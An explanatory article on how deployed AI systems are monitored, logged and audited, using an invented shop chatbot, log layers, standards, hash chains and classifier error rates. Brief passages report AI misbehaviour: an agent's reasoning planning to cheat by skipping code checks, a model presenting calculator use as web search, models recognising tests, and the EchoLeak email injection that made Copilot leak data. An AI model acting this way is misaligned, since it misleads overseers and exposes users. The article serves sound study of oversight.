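# Monitoring, logging and telemetry for deployed AI systems: what is recorded, who sees it and how it fails

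## What is monitoring of a deployed AI system, and why is it done?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data about the system while people use it, and examining that data to see how the system behaves and what people do with it. A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software and tools around it. The company that developed the model, the businesses that build products on it and the firms whose computers run it can all monitor the system, and sometimes a government does too. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI, but AI systems are harder to monitor because they can keep running and answer promptly while giving wrong answers.

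### A shop's chatbot and who can record it

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances has a chatbot on its website. The shop pays an AI company for access to the model behind the chatbot, which the company runs on machines rented from a cloud firm. A customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought forty days ago. The chatbot looks up her order, tells her that the shop accepts returns for sixty days, and emails her a return label. The shop's actual limit is thirty days, so it refuses the refund.

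Deployed chatbots have given customers false information about company policies. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a coding-software company, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. News of the rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users.

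In the kettle case, the AI company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or offers it to others. The shop is the *deployer*, which uses a provider's system in its own product or work. The chatbot is an *agent* because it carries out a task in several steps using tools, here an order database and an email system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread requests among the typical failures of customer-service agents.

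The shop can record the most, because it has the whole conversation, the customer's account, the order and the steps the chatbot took. The customer has at best a screenshot. The provider receives the text of each message and the shop's standing instructions to the model, but it learns the customer's name only if she types it or the shop passes it on. It also can't tell that sixty days is wrong unless the shop wrote the real limit into those instructions. But it receives messages from all its business customers, so if the model invents return rules in a thousand shops, the provider is best placed to notice.

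What the cloud firm can see depends on the arrangement. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe several arrangements. Microsoft hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral, so it receives and processes the usage data, although users and application developers often expect privacy from it. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider of ChatGPT. If the shop downloaded an openly available model and ran it on its own hardware, no outside company would receive any data. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, also discuss people affected by somebody else's use of AI, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's system. These people may hold no records.

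A *log* is a time-stamped record of events, which the operator keeps for later examination: at 14:02:07 the message arrived, at 14:02:09 the chatbot queried the order database, at 14:02:13 it replied. *Telemetry* is data that a running system sends automatically to its operator, such as response times and error counts. A *trace* links all the records of one request, from the customer's question to the email with the label. An agent's final reply is a poor substitute for the trace. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that the last message can hide whether an agent repeated steps without making progress, made needless tool calls or reached a correct answer through an unsafe action. In the kettle case, only the trace would show whether the chatbot misquoted the returns policy after opening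 it or never opened it.

This becomes monitoring only when a person or a program examines it. The refused refund makes the episode an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If an employee had caught the invented rule before any customer relied on it, it would have been a *near miss*, which only some definitions of incident include.

The usual software alarms would not have gone off, because the server was up, the reply was quick and no error code appeared. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures. Once the customer complains, the shop will have little to investigate with unless it has kept logs. According to Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, a company in this position may have to investigate the error, find out whether other users received it too, and preserve its records.

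### Why testing before release is not enough

Even if the shop had asked its chatbot five hundred questions about returns before launch and checked every answer, it would still have had good reason to monitor the chatbot afterwards.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It writes a reply one fragment of text at a time, scoring every possible next fragment and usually drawing one at random, with higher-scoring fragments more likely to be drawn. Operators can switch off the randomness so that the top-scoring fragment is always chosen, but replies may still differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to servers processing different customers' prompts together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers, and because computers round, a different order gives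 slightly different scores. When two fragments are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and so the text that follows.

For work like the shop's, the variation is large. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks three times each. In English, the agents succeeded on 62% of attempts, but they succeeded on all three attempts for only about 41% of tasks. Part of the variation came from the customer, which was played by another AI model, and the three models in the experiment were not at the frontier. Tests on other tasks also found large variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time, so one passed test is weak evidence that an agent will succeed with the next customer.

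Customers also do things that testers never thought of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI note that test suites tend to cover too few kinds of use. Testers also often pick prompts because they provoke failures, so the failure rate in testing is a poor guide to the rate in use. To predict that rate before release, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted again in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total.

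Forecasting a model's behaviour before release is useful, but a developer has to monitor the model after release to find out whether the forecasts were right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is a good result for this kind of prediction. The worst miss for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the count after release was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and their main sample left out traffic from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, such as a shop's chatbot.

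A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

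That measures what a model can do when asked. It does not show that models consider the question unprompted or behave differently once they have an answer, and Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. They also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. If that carries over to ordinary use, good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence than it appears, and many tests are very easy to recognise. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic.

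Developers can look for this in their own records. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model remarked that it was in a test during safety tests and during real use. The two rates were similar, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. As the report cautions, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers need data from real use to make this comparison.

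### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

Checking whether a system has invented a returns policy is a different job from checking whether a server is slow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these jobs into six kinds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published the study in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The study defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is at least partly in operation.

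| Kind | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Staff compare a weekly sample of answers with the written returns policy. |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | An alert goes out when replies take longer than ten seconds. |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | The shop counts how many customers give up and ask for a human. |
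| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A filter looks for people who try to talk the chatbot out of another customer's address. |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and rules? | A lawyer checks what the chatbot tells customers about their right to cancel. |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wide downstream effects? | The shop compares wrongly refused refunds between customers who write in different languages. |

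Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds overlap. The sixty-day promise is a failure of functionality, and it may also be a compliance problem if it misled the customer about her rights.

Rao and colleagues developed the categories from published papers and workshops. They started in April 2025 with 23 papers and a draft list, which they wrote partly with the help of three language models that sorted the abstracts. In April and May they held three online workshops, the first with 33 specialists from federal agencies, the second with 26 invited outsiders, and the third with 157 attendees, who proposed their own categories before seeing the draft. These figures add up to 216, although the study elsewhere gives a total of over 250 participants, about 200 of them outside experts. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The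 team sorted excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87, in the same way.

The practitioners who attended complained that logs are scattered across many machines, that it is often unclear what to measure, and that nobody has a plan for responding to anomalies. Human factors made up a larger share of their remarks than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

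The method cannot show how often monitoring misses something, because nobody inspected a sample of deployed systems and counted. The attendees had a professional interest in monitoring and reported what bothers them, so a problem that many of them mentioned may be common, or may just be irritating. The wider literature does not provide a rate either. Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool in 78 sources. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production.

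### How far monitoring should reach

Rao and colleagues consider only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. They exclude the spread of AI and its economic effects, citing tractability. Stein and colleagues propose a broader scope. They want to link information about which businesses build on which models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and social effects follow, and they want governments to take an active part in gathering it.

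Monitoring within NIST's scope would check whether the shop's chatbot quotes the right return period. Stein and colleagues would also want to know how many shops rely on the same model, and so might make the same mistake at once, and what happens to the staff who used to answer such questions. In one of their own examples, many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, so an applicant treated unfairly by one employer's system may be treated the same way by the next.

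Their paper argues for a position without testing it. Much of the support for its argument comes from other industries, such as drug safety and transport accident investigation, where they judge monitoring to have been at least partly effective. But they seem right that no party in the chain can answer the wider questions from its own logs. Somebody would have to combine records from many companies, and those records concern people. Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom.

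### What a fuller record reveals

This conflict arises even in a single conversation. To find out why the chatbot promised sixty days, the shop needs the customer's exact words, the order the chatbot looked up, the instructions it had that day and every step in between. From a count of wrong answers alone, the shop would know that something was broken but not what. But the same trace also contains the customer's name, address, purchases and anything else she chose to explain. Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about a bereavement fare, so an engineer reading that conversation to find the error would also have read about a death in the family.

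As these records accumulate, they can put users' privacy at risk. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, the security researcher Fowler describes finding about 3.7 million chatbot records from the US company Sears Home Services in databases that anyone could open. They included transcripts, audio recordings, names, home addresses and phone numbers. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that even with names removed, timestamps and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them. Summaries of thousands of conversations protect people better, but they obscure the details of any single failure that needs explaining. A company that keeps the full records private to protect its users also withholds them from anyone who might check its account. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how frontier models behave rests on private data that often only the labs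 that built the models can see.

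## What do the logs record?

The records an investigator needs depend on what may have caused an AI agent's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups and matches each group with the records that could confirm it or rule it out. System factors come from how a company built and configured the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. This term describes behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

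Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop now lets its chatbot pay refunds, and the chatbot sends $45 to the wrong customer. The records that could explain the mistake come in layers, from server measurements up to the shop's own paperwork, and each layer exposes different information about the people involved.

### The layers of a log

Infrastructure measurements cover how long each reply took, whether an error occurred and what the reply cost. They show whether the service was working, which can matter even when the conversation looks normal. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually looks up a person's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the orders and gives generic advice. The customer would notice only poor advice, but the error would be in the log. These measurements reveal little about anyone unless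 so few people use the system that a burst of activity points to one of them.

Request metadata shows which account sent a request, when and from where, and which version of the model answered. Ezell and colleagues also want logs to include settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, because an investigator may need to rerun the incident. Even without the text of the conversation, metadata can reveal that a customer wrote to the shop at three in the morning on four nights in a row. Replacing her name with a code does not remove the pattern, because the shop must use the same code for all her sessions to link them.

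The content layer holds the prompts, the replies, any uploaded files and whatever the system read from elsewhere. Reviewers can use it to see what the person asked for and what information the model received. The outside material matters because it can contain instructions that the system follows. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since repaired, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information. Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices omit the records needed to explain why the agent complied, including the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. Content is also the most revealing layer, and it can expose people who never used the system, such as the sender of an innocent email that the agent read.

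An agent's log also needs to include its tool calls (the requests it sends to other software), their results and the permissions the agent had. An investigator can use these to tell what the agent did and whether it was allowed to do it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies record the state of a tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also recommend recording whether the agent got access through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. Even so, browser snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Tool calls also expose a person's affairs outside the conversation, including purchases, bookings and balances.

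Many agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text can in principle provide evidence about all three groups of causes. During a test, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the agent's actions.

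Safety scores come from a classifier, a program that sorts messages or actions into categories such as harmless and suspicious. A logged score shows whether this automatic check noticed anything. It is hard to interpret later without the classifier's version and the threshold in use at the time, since a score of 0.7 leads to a block if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. The score records a suspicion about someone, possibly a mistaken one, and that person usually does not know the score exists.

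User feedback shows the operator whether a user thought something had gone wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Praise is weaker evidence than complaints, because users may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct. A rating or problem report can also lead its reader to the whole conversation. For example, users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which the company uses to find the logs.

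Organisational records document why the system was set up as it was. Sidhu and colleagues include design changes after release, documented safeguards, the risks that managers accepted and how decisions were approved. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Transcripts alone could not have explained this, because the cause was a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. A list of changes doesn't always identify the cause, though. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company knew what it had changed but could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Organisational records mostly expose the actions of employees. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*,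 a guide for heads of corporate security, for example, recommends logging who changed a model and when.

### A refund sent to the wrong customer

A trace of the shop's mistaken refund might consist of seven records:

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Customer's message | Maria Lopez, account C-204, asks for a refund on the toaster from order 8841 |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Start of task | Agent R-3, model version 5.1, instructions version 14; may refund up to $100 without approval |
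| 3 | 10:02:14 | Search | Agent asks the order database for toasters returned by anyone named Lopez |
| 4 | 10:02:15 | Search result | Order 8841, account C-204, $45; order 8814, account C-731, $45 |
| 5 | 10:02:17 | Payment instruction | Agent tells the payment system to refund $45 on order 8814 to account C-731 |
| 6 | 10:02:19 | Payment confirmation | Payment system reports $45 sent to account C-731 |
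| 7 | 10:02:20 | Reply | Agent tells Maria Lopez that her $45 is on its way |

With all seven records, the shop can locate the error. The customer gave the right order number. The database returned both orders with the right accounts, and the payment system carried out the instruction it received. Between records 4 and 5, the agent confused 8841 with 8814.

Without records 4 and 5, the shop would still know that Lopez asked correctly, that the agent searched for her order and that the money went to C-731. But three explanations would fit these facts equally well. The database may have returned the wrong account, the agent may have picked the wrong one from a correct list, or the payment system may have misdirected a correct instruction. The shop could no longer establish that the agent was at fault, so it wouldn't know which of the three to repair.

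Restoring record 4 would rule out only the database, and restoring record 5 would rule out only the payment system. The agent would remain a possible cause in either case. Deleting record 7 instead would have barely affected the investigation, even though it is the reply the customer sees.

Even the full trace has limits. An agent consists of a model and the surrounding code, often called scaffolding, which passes text between the model and its tools. Record 5 would look the same if the model had written 8841 and the scaffolding had garbled the number. This is why Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component separately. The trace also doesn't show why the shop's software let an agent pay somebody other than the person asking. Perhaps nobody built a check against this, or perhaps an employee switched it off the day before to clear a backlog. To find out,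 the shop would have to look in its organisational records. The trace also creates a privacy problem, because this record of a stranger's conversation includes the purchase of the second Lopez, who never contacted the shop that morning.

### Joining records from several companies

The example puts all seven records in one place, but in practice an outside payment firm may hold the full details of record 6, and the model's provider may hold the model's raw output unless the shop has an agreement that the provider stores nothing. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine a similar gap for a business that builds on another company's model. They worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a design for a system that ranks job applicants. They argue that the missing technical information could prevent the builder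 from showing that the system meets its legal requirements, and could leave the employer with little real oversight of the system it uses.

The records can be joined only if all the companies' logs share an identifier. The TechTarget list begins with the ID of the user or agent that started an action, and Ezell and colleagues ask for identifiers of the session and of the model or component involved. R-3 in the table is an agent identifier, which lets the shop find everything that agent did, including any other refunds it misdirected that day.

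Such a label is limited evidence. The shop may keep calling its agent R-3 after replacing the model inside it, so an investigator also needs the model version. If five agents share one password to the payment system, the payment firm can't tell them apart. Any program can write "R-3" in a message, so the recipient needs a way to verify it, such as a cryptographic signature. The label also doesn't show who gave the agent its task or who is responsible for the result. A verified identifier that stayed with an agent across companies would solve some of these problems. But if the agent worked for one person, the identifier would also link her dealings with her bank, pharmacy and employer.

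Logs are harder to join when agents call other agents. Suppose the shop's agent passes refunds to a second agent, which the payment firm runs. The shop then has Lopez's request and a confirmation, but the search and the choice of account happened in the payment firm's system. To reconstruct the task, an investigator needs each call to carry the identifiers of the whole task and of the call that triggered it. If one company drops those identifiers, the events further down that branch can't be linked to the rest of the task. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems in existing agents may not support this kind of tracing.

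Mismatched clocks can also make a log show events in the wrong order. If the payment firm's clock is four seconds slow, its confirmation will be stamped 10:02:15, two seconds before the instruction that caused it. Someone reading the merged log could conclude that the payment system acted on its own.

### Technical standards for logs

Companies can combine their records more easily if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source software project, has made one attempt at a common vocabulary. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover prompts and replies, measurements, calls to a model and the steps of an agent. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. For a call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend naming the span after the operation and the model requested.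 OpenTelemetry notes that the provider named in the record may differ from the company that actually supplied the model.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing, and the database company Greptime (2026) lists the revisions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI company behind a model, so a search that uses the old name will miss the new records. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 separated calls to an outside agent from steps within the same program. The project asks developers whose software already uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old format as the default, so two companies can both follow the conventions and still produce logs that don't match. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development",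 and the repository had no official release.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the European edition of a draft international standard on logging for AI systems. Its typical log entry contains a time, a source, an event-type code, the data and a severity level. The draft bases the choice of which events to log on a risk assessment and requires the system's documentation to justify that choice. It also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running.

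Neither this standard nor its European companion was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that the international text had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards institute DIN, numbers the international standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a project. The European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. According to VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, it refers to the international text and adds requirements meant to support the EU's AI Act, for instance on logging after a product reaches the market.

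### Volume and sampling

Recording everything an agent does can take a lot of storage. If an agent takes forty steps per task and the operator saves a half-megabyte screenshot at each step, one task produces 20 megabytes of screenshots, and 20,000 tasks a day produce 400 gigabytes. CEN-CENELEC cautions that logging can also slow a system down, and its draft has companies state what the system will do when the memory for logs is full. The draft also permits logging at varying rates, for example more often during a cyberattack.

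Many operators keep only a sample of their logs. If the shop keeps one trace in a hundred, chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of keeping the trace of the misdirected refund. If the same fault occurs twenty times, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The shop has to keep or discard whole traces, because if it kept each record independently with a probability of one in ten, it would preserve all seven records of a given trace only once in ten million cases.

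A better rule is to keep every trace in which money moved or an error occurred, and to sample the rest. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could store complete logs for longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident. But somebody has to guess in advance which traces will matter. The false promise about returns in the shop's earlier conversation involved no payment and no error, so under this rule it would have been kept only if it happened to be sampled.

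### What developers measure but do not log

Logs omit some information for reasons other than volume. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) searched 85 GitHub projects for calls to 20 software libraries that measure or improve qualities such as privacy, fairness and explainability. They then compared those calls with what the projects logged. Of the 5,733 calls, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 concerned fairness. The fairness libraries can calculate, for example, whether a system approves one group of applicants more often than another. Developers used these libraries but did not log the resulting metrics for fairness, privacy or explainability.

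An auditor who arrives a year later would then see that a developer had written code to check for unequal treatment, but not what the check found or whether the result got worse. The finding is more striking because Foalem and colleagues chose only projects that showed some concern with these qualities. But code on GitHub is not the same as a company's live system, and a team may keep such results in a report outside the code. The researchers also proposed a list of metrics to log and asked practitioners to assess it. Only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited, so the support for the list is much weaker than the evidence for the gap in logging.

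Closing the gap would reduce customers' privacy. To compare how often it wrongly refuses refunds to different groups of customers, the shop has to record each customer's group or guess it from the language they write in.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log can also be complete when the operator writes it and incomplete when an investigator reads it. An operator that faces a lawsuit has a motive to alter records, and so does an employee who made a mistake. A common technique for exposing such changes is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a number of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same number. Each new hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

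hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins two items end to end. As a toy example, let the records be three refunds of $180, $240 and $310, let the starting value be 00, and let H be the remainder after division by 97.

| Record | Earlier hash ‖ record | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ = 180 | 00180 | 83 |
| r₂ = 240 | 83240 | 14 |
| r₃ = 310 | 14310 | 51 |

Suppose an employee changes the second refund from 240 to 040. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 08 for that record instead of the logged 14, which exposes the change. A more careful employee would also recalculate the hashes from that record onward, making the chain 83, 08, 65, and nothing inside the log would look wrong. But if the shop had sent the final hash, 51, to an auditor the evening before, the auditor would see that the log now ends in 65. A hash held elsewhere protects only the records up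 to that hash, so an auditor who had received only the first one, 83, could not detect the change.

Division by 97 is far too weak for real use, because changing 240 to 337 leaves the hash at 14. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and is designed to make finding a second record with the same hash infeasible.

CEN-CENELEC's draft describes integrity checking as making sure log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering. A hash chain helps only with tampering. If faulty scaffolding had written C-204 in record 6 while the payment system sent the money to C-731, the chain would have preserved the false entry. If somebody had switched logging off at 10:02:14 and on again at 10:02:18, the search, its result and the payment instruction would never have entered the chain, but every remaining hash would still have been correct.

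## How are dangerous uses and failures detected in the traffic?

A large provider logs far more messages than people could read, so software does most of the reading and passes a small share of conversations to human reviewers.

### From an automatic flag to a decision

In the usual sequence, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, fast classifiers check the user's message and the reply for harmful content while the system is still answering. Slower classifiers then analyse whatever the fast ones flagged, and they can use more computing power because no user is waiting for them. Other programs periodically search the stored logs for failures that the fast checks may miss. People examine the remaining alerts, discard the false ones and decide how serious the others are.

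Some misuse is visible only as a pattern. A person who asks a shop's chatbot for a stranger's address once may have mistyped an order number, but forty such requests in one night are probably deliberate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and political influence campaigns. Anthropic uses software to find harmful use of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The software summarises the activity, then summarises the summaries, to pick out users for human review.

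A fast classifier can also block a reply instead of only flagging it, but then each mistake affects a user before anyone has checked it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter of this kind that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

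OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company detects potential violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems first flag exchanges using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful material. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal without correctly identifying what the user meant. For example, a horror writer can use many of the same words as someone planning an attack.

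The reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, send it for closer review or find that the user broke the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible danger to others. In October 2026 the company also announced milder measures. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

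OpenAI's April description gives no figures for how many flags reviewers dismiss or how many appeals succeed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the 200 referrals. The count alone doesn't show whether OpenAI refers accounts too readily, because that depends on how many accounts the software flagged and what the reviewers found in them. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

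### Why most flags are false

When dangerous users are very rare, even an excellent classifier will mostly flag harmless people. A hypothetical service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The classifier catches 99 of the 100. But 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users is about 100,000 people, so the probability that a flagged user is dangerous is

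99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The 99% is the share of dangerous users that the classifier catches, and it is easy to misread as the share of flags that are correct. Statisticians call the mistake base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare the dangerous users were to begin with.

Suppose the company adds a slower program that reads the whole conversation of every user the fast classifier flagged. The program keeps the flag on 95% of the dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones.

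| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the fast classifier | 99 | about 100,000 |
| After the slower program | 94 | about 2,000 |

Now about one flagged user in 22 is dangerous. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per account, the review time falls from almost 17,000 hours to about 350. But the company misses six dangerous users instead of one, and reviewers still read the private messages of about 2,000 people who did nothing wrong. The company could avoid this intrusion by letting the software decide alone, but then it would ban all 2,000 of them.

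The improvement depends on the 2% also applying to the people the fast classifier flagged. Their messages are harder to judge than ordinary users' because something in them already looked dangerous. If both programs make the same mistakes, the slower one will clear far fewer of these people.

The example also assumes that the classifier judges each user only once. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends a thousand messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A provider that checks every message therefore needs a much lower error rate, or a rule that ignores a single weak flag.

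Good test results provide little evidence of how well a classifier will detect dangerous uses in real traffic. For example, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

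These percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use. Overall accuracy means little when dangerous use is rare. In the invented example, a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9999% of users. Zero false flags in a test of that size also don't prove a very low error rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them, and a 1% error rate would mean wrongly flagging a million of the hundred million users.

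When events in the Middle East were in the news, the nuclear classifier flagged some users' harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear weapons as attempted misuse. A later stage, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice, but its account supports this with only a few examples and gives no error rate for real traffic.

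### Alert fatigue

False flags also affect reviewers, who tend to pay less attention to each alarm after seeing many false ones. This is called *alert fatigue*. In the invented example, a reviewer who checks 48 accounts a day straight from the fast classifier will see a dangerous user about once a month. If the slower program filters the flags first, the reviewer will see about two a day. Without that filter, a tired reviewer may dismiss the one real case in a thousand as quickly as the rest, even though the classifier caught it.

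A company can reduce reviewers' workload by raising the score at which the classifier flags a user. Suppose a higher score cuts the false flags from 100,000 to 10,000 but catches only 80 of the dangerous users instead of 99. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 19 additional missed users would do and how well reviewers would have coped with the longer list. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies revisit such settings regularly, and they expect the balance to become harder to maintain as AI systems and the programs that monitor them grow.

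### Failures that people notice first

People report some of the incidents that the software misses. Sidhu and colleagues' figure of 38.3% for human-reported incidents comes from Microsoft's records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of incidents for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. The incidents occurred between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The researchers kept only those that engineers had resolved or brought under control, and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

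People reported only 13.7% of incidents in the other services, a smaller share than in the AI services. The AI services' automatic monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), which Chen and colleagues note delay work on real incidents. They also mention that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many monitors were adapted from tools for ordinary software. The AI services had less varied monitoring too, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services.

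The researchers also examined a selection of severe incidents that had a detailed explanation of the cause. Half involved slow or unreliable service, and another 36% were failures to get a model or its computing resources running. In the remaining 14.5%, the service ran normally but the output was bad, as with the shop's sixty-day promise, and it was often users who noticed. This group includes faults in the content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked valid requests. These faults made up 3.8% of the severe incidents, so a provider has to monitor its filters as well as its model.

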